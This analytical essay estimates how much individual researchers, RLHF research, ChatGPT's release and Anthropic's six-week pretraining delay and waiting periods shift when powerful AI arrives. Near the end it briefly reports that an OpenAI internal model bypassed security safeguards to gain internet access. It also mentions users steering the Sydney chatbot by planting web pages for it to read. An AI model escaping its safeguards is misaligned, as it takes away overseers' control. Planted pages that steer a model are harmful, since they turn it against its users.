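Automating AI research makes the timing harder to work out. Davidson's quick best guess is that once AI systems do the research, software would improve 3.3 times as fast and AI progress overall would be 2.1 times as fast, even without runaway growth. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives about a 60% chance that better software alone will compress more than three years of progress into less than one. If a gain stayed the same size, 70 minutes at today's pace would become 33 minutes at 2.1 times the pace and 23 minutes at three times.

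But that is only true of work that doesn't help bring about the automation. If a researcher's work leads AI systems to automate AI research 70 minutes earlier, whatever follows from the automation tends to come 70 minutes earlier too. Her head start shrinks only to the extent that later progress depends on things with their own timetable, such as building chip factories. An alignment technique that makes a chatbot more pleasant to use could easily lose its value during rapid automated progress, but one that makes AI agents reliable enough to run experiments would keep more of it.

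A small head start will not necessarily grow if AI begins to improve itself. Cunningham and colleagues find that such growth would sustain itself without more chips or staff if a one per cent improvement in the efficiency of AI software sped up the discovery of further improvements by more than one per cent. If the response is weaker, growth dies out, and if it is exactly one per cent, growth is steady. They calculate that each extra point on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimate the real figure at 9%, based on engineers at Anthropic who reported being four times as productive with AI. The engineers' figure is probably an exaggeration, though Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect is getting stronger.

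Even above the threshold, a head start in days needn't grow. If nothing outside the process changes, a field that is one day ahead reaches every later stage one day early, although the gap in capability on any given date becomes huge because so much happens in a day. Runaway growth therefore makes it more important who is ahead in a race, but it doesn't make one researcher's early contribution worth more days.

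### Researchers far from the average

The formula divides the field's progress equally among researchers, but some contribute much more than others. Suppose the top 10% of researchers make half of all contributions, while the bottom half make 15%. Researchers in the top 10% then contribute five times the average, which raises their estimate from 70 minutes to almost six hours. Those in the bottom half contribute 0.3 times the average, which lowers theirs to 21 minutes.

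The skew may be far greater than this at the top. If ten of the 3,000 researchers were responsible for a third of all progress, each of them would contribute as much as 100 average researchers, and one year of their work would bring the milestone forward by nearly five days. The other 2,990 would each bring it forward by about 47 minutes, well below the overall average of 70 minutes.

The shortage of chips may make this worse. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. In the model, faster coding helps less as a project runs short of computing power for experiments, but better taste gets more out of each experiment. A researcher whose judgement makes 5% of the field's experiments 20% more informative has in effect given the field 1% more experiments, while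 one average researcher out of 3,000 adds 0.03% to its labour.

People like this are probably also harder to replace, so multiplying average productivity by average replaceability discounts the largest effects too heavily. A researcher who uses the formula for herself also has to decide where she stands in the distribution. Most people are below the average, since a few others pull it up. Someone who has already invented a method that every AI company uses has good reason to put herself much higher, and Christiano's estimate of his own effect on AI timelines is accordingly far larger than a few minutes.

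### An estimate for one small project

*A BOTEC estimating the effects of an AI capabilities project* (a BOTEC is a back-of-the-envelope calculation) attempts a similar calculation for a real project, a tool to automate part of programming. The engineer building the tool doubted that it could do significant harm by speeding up AI. The estimate assumes that the project would take 400 hours, or 0.2 years of full-time work, that it would affect AI timelines as much as a typical project of that size, and that faster AI progress makes human extinction more likely. On these assumptions, the project would shorten the lives of people now alive by about 17 years in total, or roughly 370 hours of life for every hour of work.

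Seventeen years of life lost through 400 hours of programming is 0.07 seconds for each of eight billion people. If the only harm came from an extinction that had a 10% chance of happening anyway, the project would have to bring it forward by about 0.7 seconds to cause that loss. With the illustrative values for a frontier capabilities researcher whom nobody would replace, the formula gives 14 minutes for 0.2 years of work, more than 1,000 times as long. The ratio is only rough, but it shows how much the estimate depends on whether one treats the engineer as a member of a small group at the frontier or as one of a great many people writing AI software.

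Critics mainly objected to the writer's choice of a typical project. One commenter argued that progress toward powerful AI comes from frontier research, most of it at the leading companies, and that the average project elsewhere might even slow AI down by distracting people from that research. On this view, an engineer who works on a side project instead of taking a job at a leading company has delayed AI. The writer agreed that if frontier work matters that much more, an average over all projects is weak evidence about this one.

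I think the commenter was right. An average is a sensible estimate for a project you know nothing about, but the writer knew what the tool was for and who was building it. If 999 of 1,000 small projects have no effect and one brings powerful AI forward by 1,000 minutes, the average is one minute, which is wrong for every project. A better estimate would start with whether researchers at the leading companies were likely to use the tool, and how long they would otherwise have waited for something similar. The effect is close to zero if they would never use it, but if they would all use it for years, the tool speeds up everything they do afterwards, and the 400 hours it took to build are a poor guide to its effect.

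Another commenter objected that the writer's reasoning would count against any improvement in computing, since people have used computers to design better computers for decades. This doesn't refute the estimate, because each improvement in a long series can have a small effect, but it does show that the calculation used almost no information specific to this project. The writer later noticed a different flaw, which affects whether the acceleration is harmful but not its size. If nobody can do much to make AI safer or more dangerous, then accelerating it might be good for people now alive, because a good outcome would arrive sooner and they would enjoy it for longer.

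## The dispute over how much RLHF research sped up AI

RLHF is the best-documented case of alignment research that may have sped up AI. Several of its developers have described what they did and why, and OpenAI published many of its measurements. In early 2023, Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, exchanged estimates of how much RLHF research had sped up AI in the comments on a post by Christiano. Their figures range from a few days to almost four months, partly because they were estimating the effects of different things.

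### How the method works

RLHF starts with a language model that can already predict text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps. First, contractors write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers train the model to imitate them. This step is supervised fine-tuning, and a developer could stop there. Next, the model produces several answers to each prompt, contractors rank them, and the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. If it gives two answers the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

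*e*^(*r*₁) / (*e*^(*r*₁) + *e*^(*r*₂)),

so equal scores mean 50% and a lead of one point means 73%. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Long Ouyang compared the reward model to the score in a video game in Arize's *New podcast on research behind ChatGPT*. The method lets people teach behaviour that they can recognise but couldn't demonstrate themselves.

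### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people judge its actions and train it to act in ways they rated highly. He expected the simple version to have problems with very capable systems, and he wanted to work on solving them. But most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training an AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in problems that might come up later. He worked on RLHF partly to change their minds.

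Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered using simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which they preferred. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify with a hand-written reward. Three of the paper's six authors worked at DeepMind.

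Applying RLHF to language took longer. In mid-2017 Alec Radford helped Christiano build a prototype, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about that time and started a larger team in 2018. He hoped to go beyond RLHF to debate, a proposed alignment method in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. The team published its first results in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). The models learned to continue a text in a chosen style, but when asked to summarise an article, they mostly copied from it.

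Irving later left for DeepMind and Christiano took over. The next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), had much better results. People preferred the summaries of a small model trained with RLHF to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The method now seemed ready for products to Christiano. Ryan Lowe came to lead the work of applying it, and Christiano left at the start of 2021 to work on theory.

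In March 2022 OpenAI's alignment team published InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and that they preferred even the answers of an InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. Training the largest version with reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. The paper concluded that, at least for OpenAI's customers, investing more in aligning existing models was more cost-effective at the time than training larger ones, a finding that a company interested only in revenue could also have acted on.

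A different team, led by John Schulman, built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, which finished training in early 2022. Schulman told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that he had earlier worked on a question-answering system that browsed the web, and that it had seemed clear the next version should hold conversations. Chat was a side project, and people at OpenAI neglected it for a while after GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview and described it as a sibling of InstructGPT.

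### Estimates for a person and for a product

Christiano estimated his own effect in a footnote he added long after publishing the post. He "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent in that period and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The last two figures are consistent, since 0.2–0.4% of four years (1,461 days) is 3–6 days.

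If nobody would replace them, an average capabilities researcher would bring AI forward by 70 minutes a year, or less than five hours in four years. Christiano therefore put his own effect at roughly 15 to 30 times that average. This is believable for someone near the top of a small field in which a few people account for much of the progress.

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, because it raised OpenAI's value and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano called the $10 billion figure "totally unreasonable" until he learned how broadly Habryka defined investment. Habryka put all AI spending in 2023, including research inside companies like Google, at $200–500 billion. Ten billion is 2–5% of that, and Christiano said he could probably agree to that estimate.

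Christiano thought a 2–5% increase in investment might bring powerful AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. A rough calculation supports the one-year estimate. An extra 2–5% of one year's investment equals 7–18 days of spending, and if 1% more money produces 0.4% more progress, powerful AI arrives 3–7 days sooner. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT as a whole sped things up by one to four weeks.

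Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. He expected much of the new money to go to projects aimed directly at general AI, and guessed that this made that money three to five times as effective as other AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives only 3–10 weeks. The other five or six weeks would have to come from Habryka's remaining argument, that there was a small chance ChatGPT made a huge difference to the race between companies. After UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

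| Who estimated | Cause | Powerful AI arrives earlier by |
|---|---|---:|
| Christiano | His own work, 2017–2020 | a few days |
| Christiano | 2–5% more AI investment | 1–2 weeks |
| Christiano | Release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | Release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

Neither Habryka nor Christiano estimated how many days RLHF as a method sped up AI. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which implies a speedup of 4–8 weeks or more. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good dialogues with supervised learning, which implies that RLHF added little to the launch's impact.

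How much Christiano himself sped up AI also depends on how likely OpenAI was to have RLHF by November 2022 without him. If there was a 10% chance that it wouldn't have, then even on Habryka's figure of 4–8 weeks for RLHF, Christiano's expected effect through ChatGPT was 3–6 days, the same as his own estimate. Habryka's estimate of 16 weeks for ChatGPT is therefore compatible with Christiano's estimate of a few days for himself.

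Christiano told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that if AI development slowed by a year at that point, faster progress afterwards would probably make up half of the delay, and perhaps two thirds. He thought the publicity around ChatGPT was probably harmful on balance, but much less harmful than a general speed-up, because it led governments to start preparing sooner.

### Whether supervised training would have done as well

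RLHF can only have sped up AI much if the alternatives were clearly worse and nobody else would have developed it soon. The first condition makes the second less likely, because companies had more reason to look for something like RLHF if cruder methods worked badly. Christiano thought that if companies hadn't adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well.

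The most direct comparison favours Habryka. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT against a model of the same size trained only to imitate contractors' answers, and labellers preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time. Under the reward model's formula, that equals a lead of about 1.0 points, and the 85% preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 equals a lead of about 1.7. On this scale, more than half of the improvement over GPT-3 came from the steps after supervised fine-tuning. But the comparison isn't entirely fair to supervised training, because InstructGPT also learned from rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, and developers can use ratings in supervised training too.

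According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the company trained its commercial model text-davinci-002 to imitate human-written answers and model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. It trained the later text-davinci-003 with RLHF. OpenAI's table of models, reproduced in *OpenAI models overview GPT 3 vs 4* (2023), lists the two as having similar capabilities. In the tests in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), text-davinci-003 did about as well as text-davinci-002 on most tasks and worse on two.

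This supports Christiano's view that the difference was modest, but standard tests don't reliably predict whether people want to use a product. One participant in the exchange had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in small Turing tests and thought ChatGPT was much better at dialogue on the day it came out. Another thought ChatGPT attracted people mainly because it was free and easy to use, and that a chatbot built with cruder methods would have excited journalists and investors just as much.

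Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, went further and trained without human ratings, fine-tuning a language model from Meta on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. People judged its answers to 300 test prompts at least as good as text-davinci-003's in 65% of cases and GPT-4's in 43%. These comparisons mix the effect of the training method with differences between the underlying models. The experiment also came half a year after ChatGPT, when it was much easier to know what a good assistant should sound like.

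LIMA was weaker on safety. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when that intent was implied. Zhou and colleagues had included just 13 safety examples in the training data, so more might have helped. Still, the result fits a commenter's suggestion under Christiano's post that RLHF may do more to prevent bad answers than to produce good ones. Preventing bad answers could matter a lot to a company deciding whether to release a product.

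Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, seemed to show what could happen without RLHF. After its release in February 2023, it insulted and threatened some users. In a comment on *Bing Chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, the writer Gwern suggested that Sydney was a GPT-4 model that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on sample dialogues, without RLHF. He later added that someone had confirmed the main part of his account. An article in Communications of the ACM had instead proposed that Microsoft tried and failed to reuse RLHF training from an older model.

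Habryka inferred that the next best technology after RLHF had produced a product that wasn't economically viable. The reply was that Microsoft had done the supervised training of its chatbot, Sydney, badly. Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA chatbot didn't, although neither was trained with RLHF. Sydney also read web pages, and some users tried to steer it by planting pages for it to read. Sydney is therefore weak evidence about what a careful company could have achieved with supervised training.

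Schulman, who was well placed to know, took a position between the two views. In a 2024 interview, he said he thought people outside OpenAI could have made something "decently close" to ChatGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3.5, if they had had access to it. In his view, one round of training on human-written answers wouldn't have been enough. They would have needed several rounds of editing the model's own answers and retraining it on the results, which he said would have been "non-trivial".

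Schulman also gave much of the credit to the chat format. Contractors found it hard to judge whether a text had been completed helpfully, but they had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should talk. Overall, the evidence suggests that OpenAI could have built a successful chatbot without reinforcement learning, though it would probably have been somewhat worse or taken some months longer.

Developers have since added to RLHF and simplified it, but they haven't gone back to supervised training alone. *Lecture 1* of Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book course describes supervised fine-tuning as a foundation, after which developers tune the model to people's preferences and train it with reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists several newer ways to use preferences, including direct preference optimisation (2023), which trains the language model directly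 on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. Learning from human preferences has therefore lasted better than the procedure behind InstructGPT. Direct preference optimisation uses mathematics from reward modelling, so it isn't clear that anyone would have found it as early without the work on RLHF.

### Whether anyone else was building it

Alignment researchers didn't come up with the basic idea of RLHF. Christiano and colleagues cite ten papers from 2011 to 2016 on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, and acknowledge that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as earlier work. They claim to have scaled it up to modern deep learning and much more complex behaviour. Other researchers used human feedback as a reward in translation, dialogue and story generation, in some cases before OpenAI's first paper on language models. None of these projects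 produced a general assistant like InstructGPT, but they make it hard to believe that nobody else would ever have tried to.

Google had strong language models and had built chatbots before ChatGPT. Schulman recalled that these chatbots were good at conversation but seemed meant more for fun, such as taking on a persona, than for work like fixing code. Google researchers had also taught models to follow instructions by fine-tuning them on FLAN, a large collection of public language tasks. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on FLAN, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the resulting model's 78% of the time.

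RLHF wasn't the only reason for this, because OpenAI's purely supervised model also beat the one trained on FLAN. Ouyang and colleagues explained that public datasets are mostly made up of tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering, which were only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted. The alignment team had collected better examples and also built the supervised model, so comparing RLHF with supervised training understates what the team contributed.

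DeepMind published Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. But DeepMind researchers had helped write the 2017 paper, and Irving worked on Sparrow after moving to DeepMind from OpenAI. Anthropic had its own RLHF project, but Habryka discounted it because many Anthropic staff had come from OpenAI. So neither company meets his demand for RLHF teams with no link to Christiano.

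Christiano thought Schulman was the best example of someone who would have tried RLHF, or something equally good, without the alignment team. He argued that Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success. Schulman's own account partly supports this, since he said that GPT-3 led him to redirect his team. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Schulman co-authored the InstructGPT paper, so his work can't show what would have happened without the alignment team.

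Habryka also thought that the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT counted against the idea that RLHF was overdetermined. He put the gap at a year and a half, but it was almost two and a half years, since GPT-3 came out in mid-2020. The longer gap helps his argument. Christiano replied that language models had improved considerably in the meantime, and that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker than GPT-3.5. If he is right, RLHF only became very valuable in 2022, so other companies had less than a year to develop it before ChatGPT showed that it was worth doing.

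Habryka and Christiano had argued about this before. Habryka recalled, though he wasn't sure, that Christiano had doubted RLHF would matter much commercially, because otherwise more capabilities researchers would already have been developing it. ChatGPT's success is evidence against that reasoning, unless RLHF contributed little to it. Christiano said he had always expected someone to develop RLHF eventually, and in the 2023 podcast he called his contribution "mostly a case of acceleration".

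The estimates depend heavily on how long the extra investment would have taken to arrive without ChatGPT. Christiano suggested asking how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had moved forward, and by how much time. If GPT-4 would have had much the same effect on investors, as he thought, the wait would have been 104 days, the time between the two releases. A 2–5% increase in investment that came 104 days early was worth only 2–5 days of the industry's spending. If nothing similar would have happened for two years, it was worth 15–37 days. With Habryka's multiplier of three to five, the two-year wait gives about 6–26 weeks, which includes his estimate, but the 104-day wait gives less than four weeks.

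A two-year wait for ChatGPT seems too long, given how many companies were working on language models and how close Schulman thought supervised training could come to RLHF. A two-year wait for RLHF itself is more plausible, because companies with a good enough substitute would have had less reason to look for it, but they would also have lost less by not having it. The effect of RLHF research through ChatGPT was therefore probably closer to Christiano's one to four weeks than to Habryka's 8–16, and it could have been only a few days.

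### Why the effects needn't add up

Christiano objected to Habryka's $10 billion figure on the grounds that Habryka's effects would add up to more than the total. Habryka tried to show that the figure passed this test. He guessed that investment varies by about 50% from year to year, or $100–250 billion, and that about half of this variation, $50–125 billion, depends on which products succeed. ChatGPT would have to account for 8–20% of that half to reach $10 billion. He thought even 40% wouldn't be crazy for the most successful AI product of recent years.

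This test was stricter than necessary, because by Christiano's later correction only the squares of independent effects have to add up to the square of the total variation. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, that total is 100², or 10,000. If products account for half of it, their share is 5,000. An effect of $10 billion contributes 10², or 100, which is 2% of the products' share. If investment varies by $250 billion, the figure is 0.3%. Habryka's estimate therefore still allows for large effects from other causes.

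Even this calculation is rough, because the causes aren't independent. For example, OpenAI couldn't have made ChatGPT without GPT-3.5. The test also doesn't account for replacement, since an effect can pass it even if most of the money would have arrived a few months later anyway.

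## What happens when a whole company enters, pauses or leaves

One researcher's effect on when powerful AI arrives is too small to observe. A company's decisions are easier to study because they are often public and change the work of hundreds of people at once. They also give a rough idea of how much one employee could affect the timing. If a leading company can delay training its next model for weeks and barely change the date of a milestone, an alignment researcher who turns down a job there probably won't change it much either.

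### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

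Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei expects this work to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in the preceding months.

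The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay shifts the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low. It comes from a model of how AI research speeds up as AI systems take over more of it.

The field would lose about two to three days, or 5–7% of six weeks, if having the new model on time would have made progress 5–7% faster for those six weeks and everything else carried on as before. This seems a reasonable effect for a single training run when the company's researchers still have their chips, their experiments and the previous model.

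Amodei calls the same delay "very substantial", explaining that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). He is talking about Anthropic's place in the race, while Lifland is talking about the date of a milestone. Anthropic could lose its lead by pausing for six weeks and still barely change when the world gets dangerous AI, especially if a rival was going to get there first anyway.

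One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to spend its computing power on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if the company used such a public promise as cover for racing ahead. If the first commenter is right, even two to three days is an overestimate.

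Moving staff off capabilities work may affect timing more than delaying the training run. If 100 capabilities researchers stopped that work for a year and nobody replaced them, a milestone would arrive almost five days later, using the illustrative figure of 70 minutes of delay per researcher per year. The real effect is probably smaller, because Anthropic can hire replacements and the remaining capabilities researchers may get more chips each.

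The AI Futures Project's model recently predicted the speed of AI progress poorly. In autumn 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. They had several ideas about what had gone wrong but no firm conclusion. The estimate of two to three days is therefore best read as "days rather than weeks".

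### Waiting before using each new model

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. Amodei wants legislation to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The aim is to slow the loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

Lifland expects a 14-day wait to cause a longer delay than the six-week postponement if the company keeps it up throughout the period of rapid automated progress. He gives estimates for two milestones: an AI system as good at AI research as the best humans, which would let a company automate its research completely, and one that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to a later milestone,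 superintelligence.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fully automated AI research (Lifland) | about 2 weeks | about 2 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| Nearly all white-collar work automated (Lifland) | about 4 weeks | about 3.5–5 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

The later the milestone, the longer the delay, which is probably the main reason why Gould and Bostock's figures are higher than Lifland's. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a new model would make research 1% faster. If researchers can't use it for 14 days, they work 1% slower than they could have for 14 days, and the field loses 0.14 days. The next 1% costs another 0.14 days, and so on. Adding up all these small losses gives approximately

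delay = length of the wait × ln(final pace / starting pace).

If progress becomes 2.7 times as fast before a milestone, a 14-day wait therefore delays the milestone by about 14 days. A 7.4-fold increase gives a delay of 28 days, and a 14-fold increase gives 37. These multiples reproduce the published figures and don't come from the AI Futures Project, but they show how a short wait can add up to a longer delay. This happens because the waiting period holds back every improvement that AI systems make to AI research, whereas a single postponement affects one model.

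The calculation overstates the effect of long waits. With a 60-day wait and a 14-fold increase in pace, it gives 158 days, while Gould and Bostock get 126. While researchers wait, they have only older models to help them, so the field improves more slowly and they miss out on less new capability. Gould and Bostock make the related point that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

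Gould and Bostock's results don't independently confirm Lifland's, because both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling. Any error in how the model treats automation probably affects both. Lifland also generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Anthropic has adopted its 14-day wait alone, so if a rival that doesn't wait reaches a milestone first, Anthropic's wait hardly changes the date.

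Gould and Bostock point out that even a 60-day wait would fall short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that gaining a year would require AI companies to cap capabilities research at 15% of their computing power from January 2027, down from 64% in their example company. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) expect such a cap to slow progress immediately and a waiting period to help mainly in the long term.

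An individual alignment researcher can't impose anything on this scale by abstaining, but she could perhaps do more by helping to persuade a company to adopt a waiting period. If her arguments raised the chance of a lasting 14-day wait by one percentage point, and the wait would delay a milestone by two weeks, the expected delay would be about three hours. That is larger than the effect of a year's capabilities work under the formula for an average researcher.

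### If a leading company disappeared

A company could also leave the race altogether. Suppose company A would reach a milestone in June 2028 and company B in September 2028, and neither affects the other's progress. The milestone arrives when the first company reaches it, so if A left, it would arrive three months later, in September, no matter how many researchers A has or how brilliant they are. If B left instead, the milestone would still arrive in June.

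The same limit applies to each of A's employees. Suppose one of them had an idea that nobody else at the company would have had for ten years. Without her, B would still reach the milestone in September 2028, so she can't speed it up by more than the three-month gap unless her work also helps B.

Amodei's "few months" is therefore a rough upper limit on how much one American company speeds up AI, as long as its rivals don't depend on it. Nobody knows in advance which company will be first. If three companies are equally likely to win, and the winner's lead is three months on average, each of them brings the milestone forward by one month in expectation. If the whole American industry stopped, the milestone would arrive when a Chinese company reached it. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models.

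The man who reported these gaps has a company in the race, but he has no obvious reason to make his rivals look closer than they are, except to impress on people how much a six-week delay matters. A bigger problem is that these companies can all learn from each other. DeepSeek, for example, matched o1 in 130 days by copying OpenAI.

Suppose a follower copies everything the leader does, with a four-month lag. The leader would reach a milestone in March 2028 and the follower in July 2028. Without the leader to copy, the follower would take until March 2029. Removing the leader would therefore delay the milestone by a year, even though the follower was only four months behind.

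Chinese companies seem to depend on American ones to some extent. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones as well. Chinese companies would have less capable models whose outputs they could train on (distillation), and worse algorithms and models to steal. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought that Chinese companies had begun to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation harder. If so, part of the 6–12 months is the time it takes to copy, and Chinese companies would need longer if they had nothing to copy.

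They also have fewer chips. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a research lead of a few months. As AI systems do more of the research, extra chips increasingly do the work of extra researchers. A country that is 6–12 months behind today could therefore take much longer than that to reach a distant milestone alone, unless it got the chips that American companies had stopped using.

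A leading company's products can also attract money to the whole industry, as ChatGPT did. Removing such a company would deprive its rivals of some of that money.

Other effects make the delay shorter than the gap. When a company closes, its rivals can take its customers, chips and experienced staff. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later joined Anthropic, told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in July 2025 that some rivals would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down, because they would have a better chance of winning and could more easily recruit people who want to work at the frontier. In the example of companies A and B, B might hire half of A's researchers and reach the milestone in July 2028 instead of September. The delay would then be one month.

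A temporary pause changes these things less than an exit does, since the staff stay and customers can keep using the existing models. The effect of a pause also depends on what rivals do at the time. Lotz notes that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, after one of its internal models bypassed security safeguards to gain internet access. If two leading companies pause at around the same time, neither can make up for the other's lost progress, so together they may delay a milestone by more than the sum of the delays each would cause alone.

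### What Anthropic's founding may have changed

Anthropic trailed OpenAI in its early years, so if the companies had not influenced each other, its founding would not have changed the date. Any acceleration it caused in those years must have come from its effect on other companies, mainly by making them hurry.

In 2023, a critic of Anthropic guessed that its existence had shortened the time until powerful AI by three to five months over the previous nine months. The guess appeared in a comment on Karnofsky's post *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, which considered a successful and careful AI lab as one approach. Most of the estimate came from the critic's belief that OpenAI had released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without Anthropic. The critic saw almost no other company at the time with products as capable as theirs, and thought that without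 Anthropic, OpenAI could have relaxed for longer after each release.

Karnofsky agreed that competition speeds companies up, but thought it was "a big leap" to conclude that releasing a product some months early makes transformative AI arrive as many months early. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, its researchers would have kept working on larger models. The companies that mattered most already had enough money to work at nearly full speed for the few months until GPT-4 came out, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive.

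The critic answered that three to five months was more likely an underestimate, because an early product brings in money and talent sooner and better AI speeds up AI research, so the gain should grow. Karnofsky couldn't see why it would, since nearly all of these things would happen at some point before transformative AI. If each happens three months early, the whole process should finish at most three months early.

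Karnofsky's reply seems right on both points. How much sooner investors invest depends on what they respond to, and he described two extremes. If excitement alone drives investment, so that money starts to flow when people first get excited and then grows at its own pace, an earlier ChatGPT matters a lot. If investors respond to how capable the best visible AI is, ChatGPT's date matters little as long as GPT-4 comes out on time. He expected something in between.

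If Anthropic caused the extra investment that followed ChatGPT's release to come four months earlier, that was worth two days of the industry's spending by Christiano's figures and about four weeks by Habryka's. Both are well below the critic's estimate of three to five months. That estimate also includes the earlier release of GPT-4 and harder competition afterwards, but these effects would have to be very large to make up the difference.

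Three to five months is also a lot compared with the estimates for the release of ChatGPT, which were one to four weeks from Christiano and 8–16 weeks from Habryka. Bringing a product forward by a few months should have a smaller effect than releasing it at all.

Anthropic still has some effect, and Amodei now concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He argues in defence that a leading company can pull others more strongly towards safer practices, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". For instance, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practices.

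But he adds that this still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses this against him, arguing that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence leads others to pursue it too, and that the company could get some of the safety benefits from second place. In June 2024, Mowshowitz had written that he didn't believe Anthropic had no effect on the race, but that an effect of "not all that much" was reasonably plausible, and more so as the number of players grew. If OpenAI is already going as fast as it can, another competitor can't make it go faster.

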